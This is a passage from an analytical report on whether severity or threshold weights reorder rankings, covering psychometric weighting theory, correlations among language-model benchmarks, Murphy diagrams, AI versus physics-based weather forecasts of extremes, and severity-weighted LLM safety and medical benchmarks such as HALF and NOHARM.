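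B also leads under weights less steep than 1:8:24. If each level of severity counts x times as much as the one below it, B moves ahead once x passes about 1.5. So people who disagree about whether a severe failure is 10 or 50 times as bad as a minor one would still agree on this ranking. An agent leads under any weights that rise with severity if it leads on the severe tasks, on the severe and moderate tasks combined, and on all tasks combined. If it does at least as well as the other agent on every task, it can't fall behind under any weights.

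### Why weights often matter little

Psychologists faced this problem when combining test scores, long before anyone ranked language models. Samuel Wilks proved in 1938 that with enough positively correlated variables, almost any weighted sum of them gives nearly the same predictions, as Wainer recounts in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models* (1976).

A simple case shows why. Take k benchmark scores, standardized so that each varies equally across models, and suppose that every pair of them has the same correlation ρ. Then the correlation between the weighted average and the plain average is

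1 / √(1 + CV² (1 − ρ) / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)).

The fraction shrinks as ρ or k grows, because what the scores share adds up under any weights, while their individual variations average out. The table below gives the fraction for three scores weighted 1:8:24. Its last column assumes that scores are normally distributed across models.

| Correlation between the scores | Correlation of weighted and plain averages | Pairs of models that change order |
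|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 5% |
| 0.73 | 0.96 | 9% |
| 0.22 | 0.84 | 18% |
| 0 | 0.75 | 23% |
| −0.3 | 0.54 | 32% |

Models with close scores change places most easily, so even a correlation of 0.96 may not protect the order of the top two.

Wainer's theorem covers predicting an outcome from k independent, standardized variables. If the best weights are spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75, using 0.5 for all of them loses little accuracy. He puts the expected loss at less than k/96 of the outcome's variance, but the average squared error of the weights is 1/48, so the loss should be k/48. With three variables, that is about 6% of the variance, which is still modest compared with the roughly 81% that the best weights would explain. But the largest weight in the theorem is at most three times the smallest, and stakes weights are often far more unequal.

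Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, compared ways of weighting ten measures to predict psychology students' first-year grades. Predictions made with random positive weights had an average correlation of 0.51 with the actual grades. The correlation was 0.60 with equal weights and 0.57 with weights fitted to part of the data and tested on the rest. Equal weights did worse than fitted ones at telling psychotic from neurotic patients, with a correlation of 0.34 compared with 0.46.

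Dawes's two conditions are that the variables should not be negatively correlated and that they must be standardized first. AI leaderboards often average raw percentages, so the benchmark on which models differ most dominates the ranking. A benchmark on which every model scores between 97% and 99% hardly affects the ranking, even if it carries a large weight.

One of Dawes's examples had explicit stakes. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a new bullet, which opponents feared would cause worse injuries. Policymakers couldn't agree how to weight stopping power, serious injury and danger to bystanders, so two researchers weighted them equally. They found a bullet that was better than the standard one on all three counts, and the city adopted it. Dawes points out that for all but eight of the bullets, another bullet was at least as good on both stopping power and harm and better on at least one,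 so any weights would have led to one of those eight.

### Do language models' scores share a general factor?

Capability benchmarks come fairly close to Wilks's conditions. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyzed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that a single factor explained 75% of the variance. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* covered a wider range of tests. The weighted sum that best captures the differences between models explained about half of the variance there, with positive weights on all the benchmarks. A second dimension, barely distinguishable from noise, separated models that were good at agentic tasks but weaker at vision and advanced math. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude. Epoch AI separately found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. The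 median was 0.79 within categories such as coding and 0.68 across them.

These correlations partly reflect the range of models in the data. Newer models tend to do better on everything, so a sample that spans several years will show high correlations whatever the benchmarks measure. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked at shorter periods. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models released after September 2024. Four models are far too few to establish a decline. Still, weights probably matter more in a choice between this month's best models than the correlations across years suggest.

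Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models and analyzed 48 benchmarks for *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. Capability benchmarks correlated about as strongly across subjects, such as reasoning and knowledge, as within them. But safety benchmarks meant to measure the same thing, such as bias or refusal, often correlated weakly or even negatively. Some seemed to measure capability instead. For example, accuracy on BBQ, a widely reported bias test, correlated more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Scores for privacy and unsafe behavior were strongly negatively correlated with capability, so the choice of weights matters to the ranking when they are averaged with capability scores.

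*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar result with 134 models and eight benchmarks. One factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted badly, while three factors explained 77%. Two benchmarks that reward refusing harmful requests correlated negatively (−0.67 to −0.77) with one that rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. When the correlation is −0.7, the ranking depends heavily on the weights. If one evaluator counts refusal twice as heavily as helpfulness and another does the opposite, their totals have a correlation of only 0.23, compared with 0.80 if the refusal and helpfulness scores were uncorrelated.

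For agents, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found a median correlation of 0.22 between safety benchmarks on 18 models from 2024–25. Two of the tests were InjecAgent, which measures whether an agent resists malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads, and AgentHarm, which measures whether it refuses to carry out harmful tasks. Four of the models show what weights can and can't do:

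| Model | InjecAgent | AgentHarm | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova-Lite | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.94 | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.32 | 0.89 | 0.61 |

Llama-3.1-8B overtakes GPT-4.1-nano once AgentHarm gets more than 57% of the weight. A company that worries more about malicious customers than about poisoned web pages could reasonably choose such a weight. But no weights on these two tests can put DeepSeek-V3 ahead of Nova-Lite, which is better on both. Nova-Lite also beats eight others of the 18 models on both tests.

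So far, stakes weights look much more likely to reorder safety rankings than capability rankings. But this evidence is about whole benchmarks, and a general factor across benchmarks doesn't show whether severe and minor items *within* a benchmark rank models differently.

### Murphy diagrams

A Murphy diagram shows whether any choice of weights on decision thresholds could change the ranking of forecasters who give probabilities for yes-or-no events. It plots each forecaster's average loss L(c) against the threshold c. A weighted Brier score is a weighted average of L(c) across thresholds. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, call the plot a Murphy diagram after the meteorologist Allan Murphy.

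If one forecaster's curve is nowhere higher than another's, no weighting can reverse their order. If the curves cross, some weighting can, because an evaluator can always put most of the weight on the side where the other forecaster does better. In the river town, where the true flood risk is 15%, the curves have these values:

| Threshold | Optimist (says 5%) | Pessimist (says 25%) | Honest forecaster (says 15%) |
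|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.026 |
| 10% | 0.135 | 0.085 | 0.085 |
| 20% | 0.120 | 0.170 | 0.120 |
| 40% | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.090 |

The optimist's and pessimist's curves cross at 15%, so either can rank above the other, depending on the weights. Neither can beat the honest forecaster. The crossing matters only if some users have thresholds on each side of it. If everyone in town has a cost ratio between 5% and 15%, the pessimist ranks above the optimist under any weights. The curves for the two classifiers of harmful requests also crossed, since one classifier was better at a threshold of 0.5 and the other at 0.05.

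With real data the curves are jagged, but an evaluator only needs to compare them at the probabilities the forecasters stated and just below those. Ehm and colleagues tried this on artificial data that imitated a real forecasting survey, with ten forecasters who each gave probabilities for 21 world events. One forecaster did at least as well as the other at every threshold in only three of the 45 pairs. For the other 42 pairs, the order depended on the weights.

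The method also works for the threshold-weighted CRPS. The evaluator plots the Brier score at every threshold z, and a forecaster whose curve is lower at every z scores better under any weights on z. Ehm and colleagues note that extending the method to all proper scores for forecasts with three or more categories doesn't seem feasible, because no comparably simple family of curves generates those scores.

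Curves can also cross because of sampling error. Ehm and colleagues compared forecasts of US inflation from a survey of professional forecasters and a survey of consumers over 129 quarters. The professionals did better at low thresholds and the consumers at high ones, but the 95% confidence bands for the difference included zero at every threshold. For recessions, the professionals had lower loss than a simple statistical model at every threshold, but the difference was statistically clear only for small cost ratios. The bands also apply to one threshold at a time, so someone who searches the whole curve for a significant difference is more likely to find one by chance.

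### What concentrated weights cost in precision

Weights make such accidents more likely because they concentrate the score on fewer items. If n items are independent and equally variable, with variance σ², their plain average has variance σ²/n. The weighted average has variance σ² × (sum of w²) / (sum of w)². Setting the two equal gives a formula for the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of w)² / (sum of w²) = n / (1 + CV²).

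Weighting equal thirds of 300 tasks 1:8:24 gives an effective sample size of about 170, which many evaluators would accept. If 10 of 1,000 items have a weight of 1,000 and the rest have a weight of 1, those 10 items carry 91% of the total weight. The weights add up to 10,990 and their squares to 10,000,990, so the effective sample size is about 12.

Such a test will reorder models even if severity is unrelated to their performance. Suppose two models get different results on 20% of the 1,000 items, and one leads by 2 points. If the evaluator picks the ten heavy items at random, the trailing model gets the higher weighted score about 30% of the time.

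One way to test whether the weights matter is to shuffle them among the items many times and count how often the weighted lead moves at least as far from the plain lead as it did with the real weights. For the two agents, random shuffling would move the lead by 5.6 points or more in either direction only about 1.4% of the time, so A's advantage probably shrinks as tasks get more severe.

The order truly reverses only if A is better on the plain average and worse on the weighted one, and each difference needs its own test. The usual method is a paired bootstrap, in which the evaluator draws tasks at random with replacement from each severity level, keeps both agents' results on each task together, and recalculates both leads thousands of times. A's plain lead is 2.0 points with a standard error of about 2.6, and its weighted lead is −3.6 points with a standard error of about 3.4, so neither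 can be distinguished from zero. If the pass rates stayed the same, the plain lead would become significant at the 5% level with about 1,900 tasks, and the weighted lead with about 1,000.

If some tasks are variations on the same scenario, the bootstrap should resample whole scenarios, because near-copies add little information. Models whose answers vary between runs also need several runs per task. A leaderboard with 20 models has 190 pairs, so a few statistically significant reversals will appear by chance unless the evaluator corrects for the number of comparisons.

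Wang and colleagues found a correlation in a small sample of models that disappeared in a larger one. With seven models, safety on AgentHarm had a correlation of −0.64 with the share of harmless records that a model correctly recognized as harmless on R-Judge, another safety test, which suggested a trade-off between caution and good judgment. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 or at most −0.5.

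Evaluators who write their own tests can avoid most of the loss of precision by writing a larger number of severe items. If severe failures should still account for 91% of the score, but 900 of the 1,000 items are severe instead of 10, each severe item needs only slightly more weight than a minor one, and the effective sample size rises from 12 to about 999.

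## Do scores for extreme weather reorder AI and physics-based models?

Putting more weight on extreme thresholds has changed the ranking of AI and physics-based weather models in some comparisons of wind and rain, but rarely for temperature. The ranking has depended more on whether forecasts are graded only on extreme cases and on which dataset counts as the actual weather.

Physics-based models solve equations for how the atmosphere moves. AI weather models instead learn from past data, usually ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of several decades of weather. They are usually compared with HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physics-based forecast. Many AI models also issue a single forecast, and most studies score these forecasts by root mean squared error (RMSE).

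Olivetti and Messori (2024), in *Do data-driven models beat numerical models in forecasting weather extremes?*, compared the physics-based model HRES with two AI models, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, on forecasts from 2020. Across all the data, GraphCast had significantly lower errors than HRES in every region, from one to ten days ahead. On the most extreme 5% of temperatures and wind speeds, it still had lower errors than HRES globally at most lead times. But HRES significantly beat both AI models on hot extremes in North America and East Asia. Pangu-Weather significantly beat HRES only on hot extremes one to three days ahead, and did worse than HRES on hot and windy extremes at longer lead times.

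In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) looked at rarer events, using the record values in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 for each grid cell and calendar month. In 2020, land areas broke these records 162,751 times for heat, 32,991 times for cold and 53,345 times for wind, counting every cell and time separately. Over all cases, GraphCast and a third AI model, FuXi, beat HRES on both temperature and wind at most ranges, while Pangu-Weather did so only on wind. On the record-breaking cases, HRES beat all three for heat, cold and wind at almost every range. The AI models' errors also grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. Zhang and colleagues took this as strong evidence of a "structural extrapolation problem".

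### Why a muted forecast does badly on record days

Both studies selected cases by their outcomes, which creates the forecaster's dilemma. This matters even if nobody exaggerated their forecasts. Developers trained these AI models mainly to minimize squared error, and a model does that best by forecasting the average of the possible outcomes. When the weather is uncertain, that average is less extreme than many of those outcomes.

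Suppose that the temperature and a physics model's forecast both follow a normal distribution around the seasonal average, with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. When the forecast is 3 above average, the temperature will then be only 2.4 above average in the typical case. Multiplying every forecast by 0.8 minimizes the squared error:

| Forecast | RMSE, all days | RMSE, days when the temperature is 3 above average |
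|---|---|---|
| Physics model | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| The same forecast times 0.8 | 0.60 | 1.18 |

The muted forecast contains the same information as the original but does slightly better overall and much worse on the extreme days. It underpredicts by an average of 1.08 when the temperature is 3 above average and by 1.44 when it is 4 above, so its errors grow as the temperature gets more extreme, even though it has no problem with extrapolation. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) makes the same objection to Zhang and colleagues' reading of the growing errors.

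Zhang and colleagues ran further tests to address the dilemma. When they considered only cases where both HRES and the operational version of GraphCast forecast a record, HRES again had smaller errors. They also drew precision–recall curves, which account for false alarms as well as misses. They shifted each forecast up or down by multiples of its standard deviation, which can compensate for muted forecasts. HRES still did better than GraphCast, a result that the selection of extreme cases can't easily explain.

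### Turning single forecasts into probabilities

Biegert and colleagues applied the threshold-weighted CRPS to every case instead of selecting some. They compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, FuXi and HRES on 2020 forecasts of temperature, wind, air pressure and rain, up to ten days ahead (Pangu-Weather does not forecast rain). With 702 start times and 29,040 grid points, they had about 20 million cases for each variable and lead time.

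They first converted the single forecasts into probabilities by isotonic regression, which assumes only that a higher forecast never means a lower chance of exceeding a threshold. Suppose a model forecasts 10, 20, 30 and 40 mm of rain on four days, and streets flood on the second and fourth. The method assigns a flood probability of 0% to the first day and 100% to the last. It gives the middle two days 50% each, because their outcomes contradict the order of the forecasts. Doing this at every threshold gives the lowest average twCRPS possible for probabilities that follow the order of the forecasts, whatever the weights. This minimum is the threshold-weighted *potential* CRPS. It depends only on how a model orders the cases, so the two forecasts in the table above would get identical scores.

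The ranking of the four models hardly changed as the threshold rose, even at record levels. GraphCast and FuXi led in most settings, and GraphCast beat HRES on monthly records for every variable and range. For values above the local 99th percentile, FuXi had the best score in 28.2% of the combinations of place, variable and range, GraphCast in 26.3% and HRES in 19.3%. In 93.5% of combinations, however, no model was significantly better than all the others.

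The method's main limit is that it removes miscalibration before scoring. It measures how useful a forecast could be to someone who knows exactly how to correct it, but a town that acts on the forecast as issued may still get too few warnings. The method also fits the correction to the same outcomes it uses for scoring. To test the effect of this, Biegert and colleagues fitted the correction to 2018–2019 data for HRES and Pangu-Weather and applied it to 2020. The two models' ranking mostly held at the 1st and 99th percentiles, but scores for pressure one day ahead were about six times as high, which means worse. They couldn't run this test for records, because the method gives no probability to values beyond those in its training data.

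In a parallel study with Zhang, they compared HRES with three AI models on record-breaking heat, cold and wind in 2022. Grading only the record-breaking cases favored HRES. Under the potential twCRPS, HRES was best at short lead times but not consistently at longer ones. Under Taggart's threshold-weighted squared error, which counts every case but tends to favor models that forecast the average, HRES came last at longer lead times. Most of the AI models' penalty came from missed records, while most of HRES's came from false alarms.

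### AI models that issue probabilities

Newer AI models produce ensembles, which evaluators can score without conversion. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, tested two of them, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, on temperatures over land in 2022. The table shows how much better each three-day forecast scored than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. The last row is that ensemble after a standard statistical correction.

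| Forecast | CRPS | twCRPS, from the 90th percentile up to records | Brier score for records |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeatherNext 2 | 25% | 22–24% | 24% |
| WeatherGen | 17% | 16%, rising to 20% | 21% |
| Corrected ECMWF ensemble | 14% | 11–12% | 14% |

The order is the same in every column. Wessel and colleagues also counted how often a record-breaking temperature was higher than every member of an ensemble. This happened for 39–45% of records with the ECMWF ensemble, 9–17% with WeatherNext 2 and 9–16% with the corrected ECMWF ensemble. The correction doesn't close the gap with the AI models on the proper scores, although it seems to on this count, which considers only the records.

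Threshold weighting changed the order for wind. Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four AI ensembles' forecasts for 2022 with ECMWF's, using ERA5 as the truth and records since 1979 as the thresholds. For wind two days ahead, ArchesWeatherGen and U-Cast had ordinary CRPS values 19.5% and 18.6% worse than ECMWF's, but their twCRPS values above the record were 18.9% and 16.1% better. The choice between these two and ECMWF's ensemble therefore depends on whether a user cares about all winds or only record ones. GenCast-mini, a small version of another AI model, was still 29.1% worse than ECMWF on twCRPS above the record.

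For heat, all four AI ensembles were better on both scores. But about 99% of WeatherNext 2's twCRPS advantage in two-day forecasts came from cases without a record, where it assigned less probability to records that didn't happen. On the heat records themselves, its ordinary CRPS was 3.1% worse than ECMWF's. Fewer false alarms are a benefit, but they don't show that a model better predicts how hot a record-breaking day will be.

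At thresholds well beyond the old heat records (two standard deviations of the local yearly extremes), the AI ensembles' advantage grew from 18–34% to 55–62%. Only 28 cases exceeded those thresholds, and ECMWF's ensemble gave exceedances about eight times too much probability overall. The larger advantage may therefore be due more to ECMWF's false alarms than to the AI models.

Very large AI ensembles have also done relatively better on extremes than overall. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study in which such ensembles matched ECMWF's reliability and discrimination on an index of extreme weather, although their overall scores lagged by the equivalent of 12–18 hours.

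### Heavy rain in the United States

Loveday and Hertneky compared GraphCast with HRRR, a US physics-based model with grid points 3 km apart. They scored forecasts up to 48 hours ahead against 32 months of six-hour rainfall measurements from weather stations. A fine grid can be a disadvantage in such a test. If HRRR predicts a storm of the right size 10 km too far east, it gets one penalty for the rain it missed and another for the rain it wrongly predicted. A smoother model that predicts no storm gets only the first penalty.

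Loveday and Hertneky therefore treated all the forecast values in an area around each station as an ensemble. The winner depended on the size of the area and on the weighting:

| Area around the station | CRPS | twCRPS above the local 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| One grid point for each model | HRRR for the first 24 hours, then mixed | GraphCast at every range |
| About 21 × 27 km | HRRR at every range | HRRR at short ranges only |
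| About 63 × 81 km | HRRR at every range | HRRR at short ranges only |

The weighting therefore removes much of HRRR's advantage. With a threshold at the 99.9th percentile, HRRR was significantly better only at a lead time of six hours and only with the largest area.

GraphCast's win in the first row is weak evidence of skill at forecasting heavy rain. For a single-valued forecast, the twCRPS reduces to an absolute error, so forecasting no extreme rain gives the best expected score unless the chance of extreme rain is above 50%, which it seldom is. The score therefore favors models that forecast heavy rain too rarely, and GraphCast predicted it much less often than the stations recorded it. After Loveday and Hertneky corrected the forecasts for typical biases, HRRR was better on extremes six hours ahead, but its advantage shrank at longer ranges.

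Weighting can also distinguish forecasters who otherwise score about the same. Loveday and Hertneky cite a 2024 study in which meteorologists beat automated guidance on temperature extremes, although the ordinary squared error showed no significant difference between them.

### Extreme weather and expensive weather

Extreme weather isn't always the weather that costs a forecast user most. A typical wind turbine produces nothing below about 3 metres per second. Its output then rises roughly with the cube of the wind speed until it reaches full power, at perhaps 12 metres per second, and it shuts down at about 25 to avoid damage. For such a turbine, the same error of 1 metre per second has very different effects:

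| Forecast wind (m/s) | Actual wind (m/s) | Error in output, as a share of full power |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 4% |
| 12 | 11 | 23% |
| 16 | 15 | 0% |
| 24.5 | 25.5 | 100% |

The RMSE treats these errors alike. An evaluator could instead convert every forecast and observed wind speed into power and calculate the CRPS of the power. Below the shutdown speed, this score is a twCRPS whose weight is the slope of the power curve. Most of the weight falls on fairly strong but ordinary winds, so a ranking based on record winds would not help the farm's operator much.

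Global benchmarks also usually weight places by area, regardless of where the turbines are. Most of the score therefore comes from the oceans, while wind farms cluster in a few windy regions. A model's global average could improve even if its forecasts got worse at every wind farm. The benchmarks also usually test wind at 10 metres above the ground, but the hubs of modern turbines are often more than 100 metres up.

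Models can rank differently for users with different costs, even on the same extremes. Messori and colleagues describe a cost-loss comparison of HRES with AIFS, ECMWF's AI model, on extreme temperatures and winds. HRES correctly forecast more of the extremes and was more valuable to users with cheap protection, while AIFS raised fewer false alarms and was more valuable where protection was expensive. The better model also varied by location and weather variable.

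### Why the studies disagree

Messori and colleagues reviewed 73 journal articles and attribute much of the disagreement to the choice of scores, cases and reference data. They conclude that physics-based models are still better at forecasting record-breaking weather. But almost all the tests they found on such weather used single forecasts from AI models trained on squared error, so that conclusion may not apply to AI ensembles.

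Nobody measures the weather at every grid point, so researchers score forecasts against an estimate, and the choice of estimate can change which model scores better. They use either ERA5 or the ECMWF analysis, the estimate of current weather from which HRES starts. Wessel and colleagues found 622,799 heat records for 2022 in ERA5 and 795,818 in the analysis, but only 317,268 appeared in both. Both AI ensembles clearly led when scored against the analysis. When scored against ERA5, ECMWF's ensemble had the better Brier score for records three days ahead, when it was night over most land, but the AI ensembles were better half a day later.

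Models tend to score best against the data they were trained on. In Van Velthoven and colleagues' comparison, three of the AI ensembles were trained on ERA5 and started their forecasts from it. When forecasts were scored against the analysis instead of ERA5, these ensembles' ordinary CRPS for temperature two days ahead was 43–61% worse than ECMWF's, and they generally lost their lead on heat records too. WeatherNext 2, which Google had fine-tuned on the analysis, was 31% better than ECMWF on the same measure of ordinary CRPS.

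This may also explain part of HRES's success in Zhang and colleagues' study. Their main comparison graded the AI models against ERA5 and HRES against its own analysis. HRES also did better when they graded it and the operational AI models against that analysis alone. But the old records came from ERA5, and the analysis exceeded the wind records 338,235 times, while ERA5 exceeded them 53,345 times. Many of the new records in the analysis probably reflect its finer detail, which HRES shares.

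Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the 2020 comparison on a coarser grid. For heat and cold records two days ahead, the AI models had smaller errors when scored against ERA5, but HRES had smaller errors when scored against the analysis. HRES had smaller errors on observed wind records with either dataset, so its advantage there is harder to attribute to the reference data, although selecting the record cases may still have helped it.

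Wessel and colleagues also scored the ensembles at 5,778 weather stations, a more independent check because neither AI model had trained directly on the stations' readings. On the Brier score for heat records, WeatherNext 2 beat ECMWF's ensemble by 10% at a lead time of three days and by 19% at three and a half days. WeatherGen beat it by 7% and 16% at the same lead times.

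## Do severity-weighted safety benchmarks reorder language models?

Severity weights have so far changed the order of language models very little in published safety benchmarks. Two benchmarks, HALF and SHARP, give enough numbers to compare a ranking that emphasizes severe harm with one based on a plain average. Of their 83 pairs of models, emphasizing severe harm reverses three, all near-ties. This evidence is thin because few safety benchmarks grade severity.

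Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass/fail rates, such as the share of attacks that succeeded. On such a benchmark, a chatbot that insults a user gets the same mark as one that gives out a usable weapons recipe. Only 36 of the 210 distinguished levels of severity, and only 14 of those justified the levels with earlier research, industry standards or usage policies. The other 22 relied on their authors' judgment or a language model's labels, or gave no reason.

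A pass/fail rate also ignores how often each kind of request occurs in real use. When Yu and colleagues combined failure rates with estimates of real-world frequency, systems with similar benchmark scores could differ about tenfold in implied risk.

### Fairness weighted by harm

*HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025) is the benchmark that most directly claims a reordering. It reports that weighting datasets by severity produces "substantially different model rankings" from an unweighted score. It tested eight models on twelve datasets, most of which measure whether a model's answers change with a person's gender, ethnicity or age. The six datasets on medicine, law, hiring and mental health have a weight of 3, those on education, recommendations and translation have 2, and those on news summaries and general chatbots have 1.

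The scores they print for each dataset don't support this. The last column below is the plain average of the twelve scores, calculated from their results:

| Model | Weighted 3:2:1, as printed | "Unweighted", as printed | BBQ alone | Average of all twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | 60.66 | 76.33 | 76 | 60.9 |
| o4-mini | 58.46 | 54.60 | 55 | 55.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 57.91 | 54.55 | 55 | 56.6 |
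| DeepSeek V3 | 52.06 | 56.79 | 57 | 52.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 47.55 | 60.34 | 60 | 48.6 |
| LLaMA 3B | 44.20 | 36.90 | 37 | 45.8 |
| LLaMA 1B | 43.25 | 22.88 | 23 | 42.5 |
| LLaMA 8B | 41.64 | 38.24 | 38 | 42.7 |

For all eight models, the printed "unweighted" score matches the score on one dataset, the bias test BBQ, to the nearest point. It is not the average of the twelve datasets, and Mekky and colleagues don't explain it. The column therefore seems to contain BBQ scores by mistake.

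The mistake accounts for most of the reordering. Seven of the 28 pairs of models change order between the printed unweighted column and the weighted one (Kendall's tau of 0.50), but only two do between the real average and the weighted score (tau of 0.86). Mekky and colleagues describe GPT-4.1 as falling from second place to fourth, but it is fifth on both the real average and the weighted score. They also report that weighting narrows the gap between closed and open models from 22.8 points to 10.8. The gap in the real average is 9.5 points, so weighting actually widens it slightly.

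Two pairs of models change order: o4-mini with GPT-4.1-mini, and LLaMA 1B with LLaMA 8B. Their plain averages differ by 1.1 and 0.2 points, respectively. If the twelve datasets are treated as a sample of the fairness tests that could have been chosen, the standard errors of these gaps are about 6 and 8 points, so neither swap is distinguishable from noise.

The weights also could not change much, because half of the datasets are in the severe group. That group already has 50% of the weight in a plain average, and the 3:2:1 weights raise its share only to 67%. With weights of 24:8:1, its share rises to 84% and o4-mini overtakes Claude 4 for first place. Even then, o4-mini leads Claude 4 by 4.8 points on the six severe datasets, which is about the same as the standard error of that difference.

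### Adding a model can matter more than the weights

A model's HALF score also depends on which other models are tested. For each dataset, Mekky and colleagues subtract the tested models' average from each model's result, divide by the standard deviation, and convert that to a number between 0 and 1. One very bad model can therefore raise the standard deviation enough to make the other models' scores nearly equal.

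This happened on SAD, a mental health dataset, which has the highest weight. LLaMA 3B and LLaMA 8B refused thousands of its prompts, often when the prompt said the user was a minor. Their accuracy scores (F1) changed by an average of 11 and 15 points when the prompts mentioned a person's gender, ethnicity or age. DeepSeek V3's changed by 1.4 points and GPT-4.1-mini's by 0.3. DeepSeek V3 was about four times as sensitive as GPT-4.1-mini, but the two got similar fairness scores, 0.61 and 0.66. Without the two LLaMA models, the same formula would give them 0.14 and 0.80.

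Removing the two weak models from SAD would also lower o4-mini's score on that dataset from 0.64 to 0.50. With the other eleven datasets unchanged, this would put GPT-4.1-mini back ahead of o4-mini in the weighted ranking. The removal would therefore affect this pair more than the harm weights did.

A model can also get a high fairness score by performing equally badly for everyone. On the legal dataset, which also has a weight of 3, the three LLaMA models had the best fairness scores, 0.75 to 0.78, but classified the cases worst. Their F1 scores were 12% to 26%, compared with 42% to 68% for the other models. A larger weight on this dataset would favor the LLaMA models despite their poor classification.

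### Medical advice and the harm of doing nothing

A medical benchmark called NOHARM avoids this problem by counting what a model fails to recommend. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) took 100 cases across ten specialties from electronic consultations at Stanford, in which primary care doctors had asked specialists for advice. In the mid-2026 version, each case also has ten variants with changes to details that should not affect the advice, for a total of 1,100 tasks.

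The benchmark lists 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Three physicians independently rated each action from 1 to 9:

| Rating | Meaning | Harmful error |
|---|---|---|
| 7, 8 or 9 | Appropriate | Leaving it out: mild, moderate or severe harm |
| 4 to 6 | Uncertain | None |
| 3, 2 or 1 | Inappropriate | Recommending it: mild, moderate or severe harm |

An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe. Their ratings fell within three adjacent points for 95.5% of the clearly appropriate or inappropriate actions. A language model then compares each answer with the list. The model agreed with physicians about as closely as physicians agreed with one another (a kappa of 0.80 versus 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement).

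The main score is a severity-weighted F1. Mild, moderate and severe harms have weights of 1, 8 and 24, and a partly covered action gets half credit. Suppose a case calls for six actions, where omitting one would cause severe harm, omitting another would cause moderate harm, and omitting any of the other four would cause mild harm. A plan that omits only the severe-harm action covers 12 of the 36 points of weight, so its recall is 33%. A plan with only that action has a recall of 67%. If all actions counted equally, the recalls would be 83% and 17%, so weights this steep can reverse the order of two plans.

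Wu and colleagues don't report a ranking under equal weights, so it is harder to tell whether the weights reverse the order of models. They tried a grid of weights, compared the ranking under each set with the rankings under neighboring sets, and chose the lowest weights at which the average agreement reached a tau of 0.95. At that level, a small step in the weights reverses about one pair of models in 40. Flatter weights evidently gave less stable rankings, so some models probably change places between equal weights and 1:8:24, though the number could be small. A stable ranking is also not necessarily a better one, because raising the weight of severe harms has little effect once they dominate the score.

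### What NOHARM found about severe harm

Depending on the model, the advice could cause severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. A baseline that recommended nothing did worse than every model, at 37%, because most severe errors were omissions, such as failing to order a critical test. In an earlier version of the benchmark, which tested 31 models, omissions made up 77% of severe errors.

Some of these omissions may be less serious than they sound. The automated grader often counts an action as missing when the answer only implies it, and many of the missing actions involve counseling or follow-up, which a doctor might add without being told. The percentages apply to a user who treats the answer as a complete plan.

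The earlier version shows that the unit of counting can also change a ranking. The two models with the highest number of severe errors, o4-mini and GPT-4o mini, each made about 40 over 100 cases, while the do-nothing baseline made 29, so doing nothing ranked better than both by number of errors. But the models' errors were concentrated in fewer cases. No model put more than 22% of cases at risk of severe harm, while doing nothing put about 29% at risk. The share of cases matters more to a patient, since one severe error may be enough to cause lasting harm.

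The balance between recommending every important action and avoiding actions of doubtful value mattered even more. Wu and colleagues measured the first as completeness and the second as restraint. Of the 31 models, o3-mini was the least complete and the most restrained. Across 176 single models and teams of models, the two measures correlated at −0.69. As with refusals and helpfulness, a ranking that combines the two depends heavily on their weights.

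Differences between the best models are harder to establish. In the earlier version, the five models with the lowest share of severely harmful cases were statistically indistinguishable. In the later version, results on variants of the same case have a correlation of 0.5 to 0.85, so the 1,100 tasks give about as much precision as 116 to 183 independent tasks. Wu and colleagues account for this correlation by resampling whole cases. The best model's severe-harm rate of 2.9% corresponds to about three of the 100 original cases.

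The ranking could also be distorted if models were trained on the answers. Wu and colleagues published 30% of the cases in June 2026 and kept the rest private. To learn how memorization would affect scores, they gave one system the published cases and expert recommendations in its prompt, and fine-tuned a small medical model on the same material. Both did almost perfectly on the public cases and clearly worse on the private ones. None of the models in the ranking showed this pattern.

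### Average harm and the worst 5%

An evaluator can look at a model's worst answers instead of assigning a weight to each kind of harm. *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) tested eleven models on 901 socially sensitive prompts. Three language models judged each answer for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable information. The main score is the average harm over the worst 5% of a model's answers (about 45), a measure financial analysts call conditional value at risk.

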